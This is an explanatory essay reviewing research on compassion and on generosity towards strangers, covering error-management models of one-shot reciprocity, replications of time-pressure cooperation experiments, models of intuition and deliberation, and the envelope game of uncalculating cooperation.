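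People's existing values seem to affect the conclusions they reach by reasoning. Small and colleagues describe a study in which people decided whether AIDS patients deserved subsidised drugs. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives gave less to patients whom they blamed for their infection. With time to think, the liberals treated all patients alike, while the conservatives still gave less to those they blamed.

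### Looking away, and feeling helpful

Understanding a drive also makes it easier to manage the feeling instead of relieving the suffering. The simplest way is to avoid the cue, for example by crossing the road before reaching a beggar. Another is to stay and remain detached. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) combined the results of experiments in which people read about someone in distress. Instructions to remain objective lowered the concern they reported, but instructions to imagine the other person's point of view did not reliably raise it above its usual level. People seem better at reducing their compassion than increasing it, at least when given only a few lines of instruction.

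People can also satisfy their compassion without helping anyone. Film audiences pay to cry over fictional characters. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans rushed to donate blood although the need had not risen, and Loewenstein and Small report that a large surplus went to waste. The donors were sincere, and many presumably felt that they had helped. Stanford's Center on Longevity, summarising *Can Insight Breed Callousness?* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2005), warns that fraudsters may exploit people's sympathy to get money.

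How far a more capable person, or an artificial agent with the same drive, would go in this direction depends on what the drive makes them want. If they want their own distress to stop, looking away is the easiest solution, and better planning will make them better at it, but looking away achieves nothing if they want the child to eat. People who feel compassion appear to want both. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues had students watch a woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks. Most of those who felt strongly for her offered to take her place even when they were free to leave, while most of the others left if they could.

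Deliberately showing people a single victim can also do good. Charities put one child on a poster to raise money for thousands, and Small and colleagues suspect that this brings in more aid than any other appeal, even if donors direct some of it badly. Replications have made this less certain, but if it is true, a donor who learned to ignore the child on the poster might help fewer children.

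## Generosity towards strangers in one-off encounters

People are also generous to strangers who show no sign of needing help. In the *dictator game*, an experimenter gives one person some money and lets them share any amount of it with someone else. The two play once and never learn who the other is. A dictator who wants to earn as much as possible should keep everything, but many give some away, even without a cry or photograph to trigger compassion.

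People are also generous to strangers outside the laboratory. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* (Krasnow and Delton, 2016) gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a foreign restaurant they will never visit again. The waiter is not a relative, will have no chance to return the favour, and knows nobody who knows the traveller. This rules out the usual evolutionary reasons for helping, so the tip looks like a loss for the traveller.

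One explanation for generosity towards strangers is that people can't be sure they will never meet someone again, and losing a friendship is worse than doing a needless favour. If generosity compensates for this uncertainty, an agent that can better predict whether it will meet someone again should be less generous to strangers. But a more capable agent may also have more to gain from a lasting relationship, which should make it more generous.

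### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

Economists and biologists usually study this problem with a game called the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pay a cost $c$ to give the other a larger benefit $b$. Paying counts as cooperating and not paying as defecting. If a favour costs 1 and is worth 3, the first player's payoffs are:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
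|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| First player defects | 3 | 0 |

The first player earns one more by defecting, whatever the second player does. The same is true for the second player, so two players who follow this reasoning both earn nothing, although each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated.

Playing repeatedly with the same partner changes this, because a player can make future favours depend on past ones. The best-known strategy of this kind is *tit-for-tat*, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, and a tit-for-tat player who meets a persistent defector loses only the first favour. A 1965 book on experiments with students already mentioned the strategy, according to *Game theory in biology*. Tit-for-tat became famous later, when it won two computer tournaments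 run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

Cooperation can last only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they did, each would gain by defecting in that round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first. A one-shot encounter is the extreme case because it has only one round.

### The cheaper mistake

People rarely know for certain whether they will meet a stranger again. *An independent replication* (Delton and Krasnow, 2014) describes a tired traveller at an airport who refuses to share a scarce taxi with a stranger. At a job interview the next day, the traveller discovers that the stranger is the head of the department. The traveller had good reason to expect never to see him again, but lost the job by refusing to accept a small inconvenience.

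*Error management* is the idea that when one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, natural selection favours making the less harmful one more often, even if total mistakes increase. The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle set it out in a 2006 review. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, give the example of meerkats, which do well to run for cover at every alarm call even though some are false. A walker does well to leave doubtful mushrooms in the ground for the same reason.

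Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, applied this to strangers. Someone who mistakes a one-shot encounter for a repeated one wastes a single favour, whereas someone who makes the opposite mistake defects and may lose every exchange that would have followed.

A short calculation shows how likely a second meeting has to be before generosity pays. Suppose the stranger plays tit-for-tat. If the encounter is one-shot, cooperating earns $b-c$ and defecting earns $b$, so cooperating loses $c$. If it is repeated and lasts $T$ rounds on average, playing tit-for-tat earns $(b-c)T$. Always defecting earns $b$ in the first round and nothing afterwards. The advantage of cooperating is then $(b-c)T-b$, which equals $(b-c)(T-1)-c$. If the encounter is repeated with probability $q$, cooperating is the better bet when

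$$q\big[(b-c)(T-1)-c\big]-(1-q)\,c>0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{c}{(b-c)(T-1)}$$

With $b=3$ and $c=1$, the threshold is 0.125 if repeated encounters last 5 rounds on average, 0.056 if they last 10, and about 0.005 if they last 100. So if repeated encounters typically last 100 rounds, helping a stranger is worthwhile even when the chance of a second round is only one in a hundred.

Delton and colleagues' own mathematical model is slightly more general, because it allows for a partner who is also uncertain and might defect. Their condition can be rearranged as

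$$q>\frac{c}{k\,(b-c)(T-1)}$$

where $k$ is the probability that the partner cooperates when the encounter is in fact repeated. If the partner is sure to cooperate, $k$ is 1 and this is the same threshold as before. If only half of all partners would cooperate, the threshold doubles. Among people who never cooperate, generosity does not pay however likely a second meeting is.

Nobody knows how likely early humans were to meet a stranger again, but Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2013), in *Meeting now suggests we will meet again*, argue that the chance was substantial, because people who travel on foot tend to stay in the same area. They simulated 125 to 500 agents wandering at random, with population densities based on those of hunter-gatherers. At middling settings, two agents who met had a 50–60% chance of meeting again, at least 30 percentage points above the chance for any two agents.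 That is well above the thresholds, although meeting someone again does not guarantee a chance to trade with them.

This advantage disappeared when the agents could reach any point in a single step. Greater mobility is also a kind of capability, and it makes a first meeting a weaker sign that a second will follow, as with the traveller in the foreign restaurant, who probably arrived by plane.

### Five hundred agents and ten thousand generations

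Delton and colleagues then simulated whether such generosity would evolve. Each generation had 500 agents, which the program paired at random. Some pairs played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and others an uncertain number of rounds. Before playing, each agent received a cue, a number that tended to be higher if the encounter was repeated. The cues for the two kinds of encounter overlapped, so no agent could be certain which kind it was in.

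In the first set of simulations, each agent combined this cue with the true frequency of one-shot encounters, and believed it was in whichever kind of encounter was more likely. Each agent also inherited a probability of cooperating when it believed an encounter was one-shot. Cooperating meant playing tit-for-tat, and defecting meant defecting in every round. Agents with higher payoffs tended to leave more offspring, which inherited the probability with occasional small mutations. The probability started close to zero, the best value according to standard theory, and evolved for 10,000 generations.

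The researchers highlight three cases, and in each a favour took 1 unit from the giver and gave the recipient 3. The thresholds in the table come from the simpler formula.

| Chance that a one-shot belief was wrong | Average rounds if repeated | Threshold | Cooperation despite a one-shot belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 | 12.5% | 87% |
| 16% | 10 | 5.6% | 96% |
| 7% | 10 | 5.6% | 47% |

In the last case, an agent that believed an encounter was one-shot was right 93% of the time and still cooperated in nearly half of those encounters. The formula predicts that it would cooperate every time, since the 7% chance of a repeated encounter is above the threshold. But the margin is small, so selection was presumably too weak to fully overcome chance and mutation.

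In the second set of simulations, the agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to form those beliefs could evolve. They became very reluctant to conclude that an encounter was one-shot. When repeated encounters averaged about 10 rounds, the agents cooperated in about 60% of one-shot encounters and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. Adding accidental defections and replacing tit-for-tat with a strategy that never forgives a defection made little difference, except when 90% of encounters were one-shot.

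These agents were rational in the ordinary sense. An agent that correctly puts the chance of a second round at 16% and cooperates because of what it might lose by defecting is making a good bet. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) called such behaviour "unbiased" in the title of their critique, *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*. Their claim that it is also "fragile" is more damaging, and it depends on how much an agent really loses by a first defection.

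### Better judgement and longer relationships

The threshold suggests that added capability could make an agent either less or more generous. An agent that is better at telling one-shot encounters from repeated ones should be less generous in the one-shot ones, because it more often knows that there will be no second round. But a longer life or larger gains from each exchange should make an agent more generous, because it would lose more by mistaking a repeated encounter for a one-shot one and defecting.

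Both effects appeared in the simulations, but how easily agents could tell one-shot encounters from repeated ones accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how often they cooperated when they believed an encounter was one-shot. The chance of another round accounted for about 33%, and the size of the benefit for about 9%. However, the researchers tried only three levels of difficulty in telling encounters apart, and these agents had to respond the same way to every encounter they believed was one-shot.

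Telling one-shot encounters from repeated ones matters more for an agent that can weigh each encounter separately. The next table applies the threshold to such an agent, a calculation Delton and colleagues did not make. It assumes that half of all encounters are one-shot, that each favour takes 1 from the giver and gives the recipient 3, and that the partner plays tit-for-tat. The first column gives the distance between the average cues for the two kinds of encounter, in standard deviations. The other columns give the share of truly one-shot encounters in which cooperating still has the higher expected payoff, given the cue.

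| Distance between cues | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 49% | 66% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 29% | 60% |
| 4 | 7% | 10% | 25% |

If an agent's judgement improved from a distance of 2 to 3 while its relationships lengthened from 10 rounds to 100, it would remain about as generous as before (66% against 60%). If only its judgement improved, its generosity would more than halve. With perfect foresight, it would never help a stranger it would not meet again, however long its other relationships lasted.

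Larger gains lower the threshold, as longer relationships do. If a favour is worth 10 instead of 3, the threshold for 10 rounds falls from 5.6% to 1.2%. But $b$ is what the agent receives, so it depends on what its partners can do. An agent far more capable than everyone around it might find favours easy to do and still gain very little from those it receives.

There is some evidence for both effects in people. Delton and colleagues note that players often don't become more selfish when an experimenter promises anonymity, but do give less when the procedure visibly guarantees it. Players in such games are also more generous in societies where people trade more in markets. Krasnow and colleagues attribute this to the larger gains that trade makes possible. Their explanation fits the model, but local customs could explain the pattern equally well.

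### A species that evolves and an individual that learns

In the simulations, each agent's generosity was fixed at birth, so generosity could change only over many generations. If a later generation became better at recognising one-shot encounters, selection would gradually make its descendants less generous. But a single agent that merely learned more would keep its inherited drive to be generous.

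An agent in the first set of simulations evolved to cooperate in 96% of the encounters it believed to be one-shot, when 16% of those beliefs were wrong. Cooperating in these encounters brought it an average net gain of nearly twice what it gave up to do a favour. If the agent then learned to judge strangers so well that only 2% of those beliefs were wrong, cooperating would instead bring an average net loss of more than half what it gave up. It would still cooperate 96% of the time, because nothing in its design makes it less generous as its beliefs become more accurate.

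An agent from the second set might change without any further evolution. It cooperates whenever its cue is above a fixed level. If it learned to notice extra signs that moved the two kinds of cue from 2 to 4 standard deviations apart, more one-shot encounters would fall below that level. It would then cooperate in about 23% of them instead of 60%. (A perfectly calculating agent would do so in 10%.)

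Most players in one-shot experiments report believing that they will play only once, and many are generous anyway. People therefore seem closer to the first design, where the generosity is in the motive. But Delton and colleagues point out that what people report may differ from the estimate that controls their behaviour, as in the second design, and they expect that evolution shaped both the motive and the estimate. A traveller who tips a foreign waiter might enjoy being generous, or might still feel, to some degree, that the evening could have consequences. Better information would change the traveller's behaviour only in the second case.

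### When a bad start can be repaired

The simulations allowed only two strategies. An agent that defected in the first round had to keep defecting, so a tit-for-tat partner would never cooperate with it again. In 2011, Luke McNally and Colby Tanner objected that real people can make amends. If a person who defects at first can start cooperating once it is clear that the relationship will continue, or if their partner is forgiving, the first defection does the defector much less harm.

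In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton and his co-authors accept that cooperating at once might have a smaller advantage, but argue that selection would still favour it. They add that someone who begins by defecting does not show the behaviour they wanted to explain, which is generosity on the first move.

Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, tested the objection. He first repeated the original simulations and got similar results. He then replaced the permanent defector with one that defects once and cooperates from then on. This made one-shot cooperation rarer without eliminating it. For the case in which agents get no cue at all, he also worked out when tit-for-tat resists such repentant defectors. With $w$ as the chance of another round after each round of a repeated encounter, his condition is equivalent to

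$$q>\frac{c}{wb}$$

The formula makes sense because a repentant defector loses very little. It gains $c$ by withholding the first favour. If there is a second round, it has to do a favour for nothing while its partner retaliates, but from the third round on the two cooperate as if nothing had happened. For favours that cost 1 and are worth 3, the two thresholds are:

| Average rounds if repeated | A first defection ends cooperation | The defector can make amends |
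|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 42% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 34% |

Repentance raises the threshold and makes it nearly independent of how long relationships last. The prediction that a longer horizon increases generosity therefore depends on the assumption that a bad start is hard to repair. An agent very good at apologising might have less reason to be generous at the start.

Zefferman's last change reduced one-shot cooperation the most. He let some agents play a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which retaliates only after two defections in a row and so leaves a single defection unpunished. He also gave every agent a shrewder kind of repentance. When its cue suggested a one-shot encounter, the agent defected once, then cooperated for as long as its partner did. One-shot cooperation declined under all 750 combinations of settings and virtually disappeared under most of them.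 Agents came to defect in the first round even when they had strong evidence that they would meet again.

Delton and Krasnow answered that their model predicts this result. In Zefferman's last scenario, defecting first is the best move even when an agent is certain the relationship will last, so the agent loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a short one. Delton and Krasnow had assumed that people already had reasons to cooperate in lasting relationships, and had asked only how uncertainty about a relationship's length affects cooperation.

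The reply is logically sound, but it limits the explanation to cases where a bad first impression does serious harm. Raihani and Bshary suggest an experiment to test whether people forgive a partner who defects at first and then starts to cooperate. Experience suggests that forgiveness varies. For example, someone who refuses to share a taxi can apologise, but the apology will probably come too late for them to get the job.

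### Is such generosity a mistake at all?

Before Delton's simulations, the usual evolutionary explanation was mismatch. On this view, early humans lived in small groups and almost never met a stranger only once, so the instincts we inherited from them misfire in anonymous experiments, as our taste for sugar does in a modern shop. Critics call this the "big mistake" hypothesis.

Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich argued in 2003 against the view that this generosity is a misfire. As Raihani and Bshary summarise the case, hunter-gatherers probably did meet outsiders they would not deal with again, for example when trading or feuding. People also adjust to the situation, cooperating less when an interaction is about to end and giving more in public than in private. Fehr and Henrich conclude that if people can tell one-off encounters from repeated ones and are still generous, the generosity is not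 a misfire.

This is a good argument against the claim that people treat every encounter as repeated. It is weaker against error management, which requires that people can tell one-off encounters from repeated ones to some extent but not perfectly. Delton and colleagues included one-off encounters in their simulations at rates from 10% to 90%, although they thought that even 10% was probably far too high for human ancestors. On their account, each favour to someone whom one never meets again is a mistake produced by a good policy.

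Fehr and Henrich propose instead that people evolved to cooperate with members of their own group even when they get nothing back, because groups of cooperators outcompeted other groups. Many researchers think the groups stayed different enough for this to work because newcomers adopted their cultural norms. But as Raihani and Bshary point out, such a history would favour generosity only towards one's own group, and players in an anonymous experiment have no particular reason to think their partner belongs to it.

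Krasnow and Delton have since defended the individual account with experiments on punishment, which poses a similar puzzle because people also pay to punish strangers in one-off games. They report that people are more willing to punish someone's bad behaviour if they intend to cooperate with that person later, or expect that person to wrong them or people they value. This fits a drive that serves the punisher's own relationships, but it is only indirect evidence about generosity, since people's reasons for giving might not be strategic even if their reasons for punishing are.

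The most serious recent challenge is to the assumption that repeated encounters lead to cooperation. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated partners who could choose how much to give instead of only cooperating or defecting. A player could therefore give more than a mean partner did but less than a generous one. Cooperative strategies often spread at first, but mutants that gave in this way could invade, and even less cooperative strategies then replaced them. Raising the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

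Competition between groups did not reliably produce cooperation either. The two together often did, and initial gifts were then high to members of one's own group and low to outsiders. Members of two groups in Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, showed the same pattern when they played a similar game once. The odds of a larger first gift were about six times as high when the partner came from the giver's own group.

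The threshold holds for anyone who lives among people who return favours, whatever made them that way, so it does not depend on who is right about this history. But the history affects which cue triggers the drive. If people are generous because they might meet again, learning that they won't could in principle make them less generous. If shared group membership triggers the drive, a perfect forecast of future meetings need not change their generosity, but learning that the stranger belongs to another group might.

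## Why people cooperate without weighing the cost

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) point out in *Cooperate without looking* that people tend to be impressed by a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and suspicious of one who first asks how many pages it has. The chance of meeting again can make it worthwhile to do a stranger a favour, but it doesn't explain why people so often do one without working out whether it is worthwhile.

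One explanation is that people cooperate out of habit, because cooperating usually benefits them in daily life and thinking it through each time takes time and effort. Another is that people who cooperate without calculating are safer partners, so others trust them and prefer to deal with them. Both could be true, but they have different implications for a mind that can think quickly and with little effort.

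### Intuition in the public goods game

David Rand and his colleagues call the habit explanation the *social heuristics hypothesis*. They argue that people's intuitive responses in social situations come from what has worked in daily life, and that deliberation adjusts these responses to the particular case. Most people deal repeatedly with the same family, neighbours and colleagues, so their intuitions should be cooperative. In an anonymous, one-time game, deliberation should make them more selfish. Someone who has lived among cheats should be selfish from the start, with or without deliberation.

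Researchers usually test this with a *public goods game*. In the version most relevant here, four people each receive $4 and choose how much to put into a common project. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $8. But each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it, so a player who keeps the $4 while the others contribute everything ends up with $10, and the others get $6 each.

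In 2012 Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people gave more in this game when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least ten seconds. In their laboratory experiment with students, the difference was 15 percentage points. But this excluded about half of the people under time pressure, because they had answered too late. With everyone included, people under time pressure gave 49.4% of the maximum and people who had to wait gave 40.8%. That 8.6-point gap is still sizeable, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

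Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated this experiment in 21 laboratories in 12 countries, with 3,596 participants and advice from Rand. People under time pressure gave 0.37 points less than people who had to wait, with a margin of error of a little over two points. The results varied between laboratories about as much as would be expected by chance.

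When the researchers left out everyone who had missed the time limits, as the 2012 study had done, a difference of 10.37 points appeared. An invented example shows how this can happen even if time pressure has no effect. Suppose that, whatever their instructions, a third of people are quick and give $3, while the rest are slow and give $2.40. The average gift is then $2.60 in both groups. If the researchers drop everyone who takes more than ten seconds from the group under pressure, only the quick people remain, and the average rises to $3. The group that had to wait keeps nearly all its members, since almost anyone can wait ten seconds, so its average stays at about $2.60. The exclusions alone have created a gap of 40 cents, or 10 points of the possible $4.

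Rand's side reasonably replies that 66% of people under time pressure in the replication missed the deadline, and that an instruction can't have much effect if people ignore it. Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, add that a later preregistered experiment solved this problem and again found more cooperation under time pressure. However, the instructions in the replication did change how long people took. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, people under pressure took 11 to 16 seconds on average, and people who had to wait took 22 to 34. The exception was a laboratory in India, where both groups averaged over 40. A better objection might be that everyone had read the rules on an earlier screen, so some people may have decided before the countdown began.

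Two other possible explanations did not account for the result. Rand had suggested that people who have played such games before learn to distrust their cooperative intuitions, and others had suggested that people who misunderstand the payoffs cooperate even after thinking. Leaving out experienced players changed the difference to −2.19 points, and leaving out those who misunderstood the game changed it to −0.64. The effect was also no larger among people who trusted others more, though the hypothesis suggests it should be.

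### Conflicting meta-analyses

Besides using time pressure, researchers have discouraged deliberation by giving people a second task to do at the same time, tiring them out beforehand, or asking them to follow their feelings. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand (2016) combined 67 studies of all these kinds, with 17,647 participants. He found that intuition increased cooperation where selfishness always paid more but had no effect where cooperation could pay, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. Among the studies that used time pressure, though, the effect was only 1.3 points with all participants included, and 4.3 points without those who had missed the time limits.

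In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 82 experiments with 29,315 participants. They also found a positive effect overall, but it was much weaker, and they could no longer detect it when they excluded six experiments that had encouraged people to rely on emotion over reason.

Asking people to follow their feelings may make them more generous, but it may also suggest that the experimenter hopes for generosity. The evidence does not show that thinking less makes people cooperate more. It is quite good evidence against a large effect of time pressure, but it does not rule out a small one.

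### A model of when thinking is worth the price

The habit explanation could still be right about why people have cooperative intuitions, even if experimenters can't easily change how much people rely on them. Adam Bear and Rand published an evolutionary model of this explanation in 2016, and *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) restates and extends the model.

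Agents meet in pairs. With probability $q$ the encounter is repeated, and otherwise it is one-shot. In a one-shot encounter, cooperating takes $c$ from the agent and gives its partner $b$. In a repeated one, two cooperators earn $b-c$ each, and if either defects, both get nothing, because the other soon stops cooperating. These are averages per round, so a long relationship counts for no more than a single meeting. (The 2011 reciprocity simulations counted every round, so much smaller chances of a second meeting were enough to make cooperation pay.)

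An agent's intuition gives the same response in both kinds of encounter because it can't tell them apart. Deliberation always can, but it requires a sacrifice. The size of the sacrifice varies between encounters and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum $D$. A minute's thought is a greater sacrifice for a person in a hurry than for a person waiting for a bus. Each agent inherits an intuitive response and a threshold $T$, the largest sacrifice it will make to deliberate.

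A cooperative default loses $c$ in each one-shot encounter but gains $b-c$ in each repeated one, so among agents who cooperate by default it is worth having if

$$q(b-c)>(1-q)c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{c}{b}$$

If a favour takes 1 unit from the giver and gives the recipient 4, cooperation is stable only if at least a quarter of encounters are repeated. A population that always defects is also stable, because nobody gains by being the only cooperator. In the model, selection favours the cooperative default over constant defection once about 30% of encounters are repeated.

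An agent that cooperates by default gains nothing by thinking in a repeated encounter, because it would have cooperated anyway. In a one-shot encounter, thinking saves it $c$. Since it doesn't know beforehand which kind it is in, thinking is worth

$$T=c(1-q)$$

on average, and the agent thinks whenever the price is below this. Deliberation therefore only reduces cooperation among these agents, since the one thing it ever does is turn a favour into a refusal.

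### As the price falls to zero

The agent thinks in a share $T/D$ of encounters, or in all of them if $D$ is below $T$. Suppose doing a favour reduces the agent's payoff by 1 and 60% of encounters are repeated, so $T$ is 0.4. The table shows what happens to this agent as thinking gets easier.

| Highest price of thinking | Encounters in which the agent thinks | Cooperation in one-shot encounters | Cooperation in repeated encounters |
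|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.4 or less | 100% | 0% | 100% |

An agent stops being generous in one-shot encounters once the effort of thinking never outweighs the benefit it expects from thinking, even if thinking still takes some effort. It continues to cooperate in lasting relationships because it benefits from cooperating there.

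Cheap thinking can even create cooperation among agents that defect by default. Such an agent thinks in order to find repeated encounters in which it should cooperate, but that helps only if its partner has also stopped to think. If the partner thinks in a share $s$ of encounters, thinking is worth $q(b-c)s$. With favours worth 4 and 20% of encounters repeated, this is $0.6s$. When the highest price is 1, an agent whose partner thinks half the time will pay up to 0.3, and so thinks 30% of the time. Its partner then has reason to think only 18% of the time, and soon nobody thinks at all. But when the highest price is 0.5, a threshold of 0.3 means thinking 60% of the time, the partner responds with 72%, and both end up always thinking. They then cooperate in every repeated encounter and in no one-shot encounter, exactly like the agents with the cooperative default. (A population in which nobody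 thinks at all still has no reason to start.)

Bear and Rand's conclusion that evolution never favours thinking in order to cooperate also depends on the assumption that every level of effort needed to think is equally likely. In *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation*, Jagau and van Veelen (2017) prove that with other distributions, agents can evolve that are selfish by default and cooperate after thinking. This can happen when thinking usually takes about the same amount of effort. If most agents already make that effort, each can expect its partner to have thought too, so it is worth continuing to make it.

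Intuition may also be better at recognising the kind of encounter than the original model assumes. When Bear and colleagues let it do so correctly 75% of the time, selection sometimes favoured agents that act on this first impression and use deliberation to correct it. For these agents, deliberation increases cooperation when they have mistaken a repeated encounter for a one-off. For example, someone might instinctively treat a person with a foreign accent as not worth dealing with, then realise on reflection that the two of them will be neighbours for years. But when repeated encounters are common enough, selection favours agents that ignore even a fairly good first impression and cooperate with everyone.

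### Free thinking that is sometimes wrong

A thinker can also be mistaken about whether an encounter is repeated. If deliberation is right with probability $y$, and everyone else cooperates by default, thinking is worth

$$c(1-q)\,y-q(b-c)(1-y)$$

The first part is what the agent saves by correctly refusing a favour in a one-shot encounter, and the second is what it loses by wrongly refusing one in a lasting relationship. With $b=4$, $c=1$ and deliberation that is right 90% of the time, the total is negative once more than 75% of encounters are repeated. Above that threshold, the agent should cooperate without deliberating, even if deliberation takes no time or effort, because it would lose more by wrongly refusing friends than it would save by refusing strangers. If deliberation is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises to 97%.

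Making thinking take less time and effort is not always enough to remove the cooperative default. Thinking may also have to become more accurate, which depends on information as much as on computation. For example, a traveller cannot work out by thinking alone whether a stranger at the airport is about to interview them for a job.

### What about people who simply want to help?

In *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, Myrseth and Wollbrant object that real altruists could not survive in Bear and Rand's model. An altruist would think, realise that the encounter was one-shot, and cooperate anyway. It would earn less than a defector, so selection would remove it. But altruists do exist, and Myrseth and Wollbrant point to people who feel sympathy or get satisfaction from giving to charity.

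The replication data support this objection, though the researchers collected them for another purpose. According to the model, people who understand a one-shot game and think about it should give nothing. In the replication, those who had to wait and had correctly answered questions about the payoffs gave between 44% and 85% of their money on average, depending on the laboratory. They took about half a minute to decide, surely long enough to notice that they would earn more by keeping the money.

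The model might still explain where a cooperative default comes from, but not why people keep cooperating after they think it over. One possible explanation is a drive, since people who enjoy being generous still have a reason to give even then.

### The envelope game

The trust explanation gives a reason not to think even for someone who can do it easily. Hoffman and his co-authors set it out in the *envelope game*, which has two players, here called the helper and the partner. Each round has four steps:

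1. An envelope arrives containing the size of the helper's temptation, meaning what they would gain this time by letting the partner down. With probability $p$ it is small ($t_S$), and otherwise it is large ($t_L$).
2. The helper decides whether to open the envelope.
3. The helper cooperates or defects.
4. The partner, who has seen both whether the helper looked and what the helper did, stays or leaves.

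If the partner stays, there is another round with probability $w$. The helper earns $a$ each time they cooperate, so a relationship in which they always cooperate is worth $a/(1-w)$ to them on average. Both the small and the large temptation are greater than $a$. The partner gains when the helper cooperates and loses when the helper defects. The loss is large enough that the partner would rather have no helper than one who cooperates only when the temptation is small.

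Suppose the partner leaves as soon as the helper looks. A helper who looks has then lost the relationship and might as well defect, whatever is in the envelope. They gain the average temptation by doing so. It is therefore best for the helper to cooperate without looking if

$$\frac{a}{1-w}\;\ge\;p\,t_S+(1-p)\,t_L$$

Now suppose the partner doesn't mind looking and leaves only after a defection. The helper can then wait for a large temptation and take it when it comes. They will always cooperate only if the relationship is worth more than the largest temptation:

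$$\frac{a}{1-w}\;\ge\;t_L$$

A helper who checks the cost before helping can be trusted only if the relationship is worth more to them than the largest temptation to defect. That is a much stricter condition than exceeding the average temptation. If the value of the relationship lies between the two, only a helper who doesn't check the cost can be trusted.

For example, if the helper earns 1 per round and the chance of another round is 0.9, the relationship is worth 10. The temptation to defect is 2 in 90% of rounds and 50 in the other 10%, which averages 6.8. The partner gains 1 from each round of cooperation and loses 20 from a defection. Each cell below shows the helper's expected total, then the partner's.

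| Helper's strategy | Partner leaves if the helper looks | Partner leaves only after a defection |
|---|---|---|
| Never look, always cooperate | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Look, always cooperate | 1, 1 | 10, 10 |
| Look, cooperate only if the temptation is small | 5.9, −1.1 | 31.1, −5.8 |
| Always defect | 6.8, −20 | 6.8, −20 |

The helper does best by never looking at the cost of cooperating if the partner would leave the first time they looked. If the partner tolerates looking, the helper's best strategy is to cooperate until the day stopping is worth 50, which leaves the partner with an average loss of 5.8.

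If the large temptation were 8, the helper would cooperate even after looking, so the partner would have no reason to mind the looking. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who could cut you out of a deal but would lose far more by ending the partnership. If the large temptation were 100, the average would rise to 11.8, and even a partner who punished looking could not count on cooperation.

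Hoffman and colleagues prove that a partner's best response can be to leave a helper who looked but still cooperated, because a helper who looks today will probably look again, and may then find the large temptation. They also simulated the game with strategies that spread through learning or evolution, starting from 10,000 random mixtures for each of 50 values of $a$. Cooperation without looking often took over when their condition held, although constant defection also remained possible. This cooperation was stable only if enough partners punished looking itself.

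### Looking that feels wrong

People seldom decide consciously to avoid looking. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that they learn or evolve feelings that make looking seem wrong. Many people would be appalled by a parent who carefully considered an offer to buy their child, even if the parent then refused, and one line of research has found that observers judge someone more harshly the longer that person considers such a trade. People in love similarly tend not to compare their partner with the alternatives. Uncalculating cooperation is a heuristic under the habit explanation, but under the trust explanation it could be partly a drive, an aversion to weighing the cost.

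The same reasoning may also explain generosity in one-shot encounters. Hoffman and colleagues consider a version of the game in which the envelope contains the chance that the relationship will continue. A person who always checks whether they will meet someone again will be reliable only when they expect another meeting. People might therefore have learned not to check, and might give to strangers in anonymous experiments because they don't check there either. In the error-management account, people help because they can't be sure whether they will meet again, whereas here they might be able to find out but prefer not to.

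Someone who helps without looking at how tempting it is to refuse can still respond to lasting changes. The condition for helping this way depends on the average temptation, which a person can roughly know without looking at the temptation in any particular case. For instance, Hoffman and colleagues expect that someone who unexpectedly becomes very successful may fall out of love, because their alternatives have permanently improved.

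### Do people calculate less when others are watching?

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, tested whether people cooperate without weighing the cost to show that they can be trusted. In one experiment, people could look up the exact personal cost of helping someone before deciding whether to help. In the other, the researchers measured how long people spent considering the cost. Sometimes another participant learned how the person had decided, and then chose how much money to entrust to them. People were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who did so received more trust, and were more trustworthy with the money, than people who had calculated first.

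This would be good evidence for the trust explanation, since thinking takes the same effort whether or not anyone is watching. But FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* lists one replication and records it as failed. Felix Holzmeister and colleagues ran it in 2024 as part of a larger project on online experiments.

*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) reports that helpers who did not check the cost were again more trustworthy than helpers who did, but the evidence that observers trusted them more was less clear. People who paid to punish someone else's bad behaviour without checking the cost were no more trustworthy than those who had checked.

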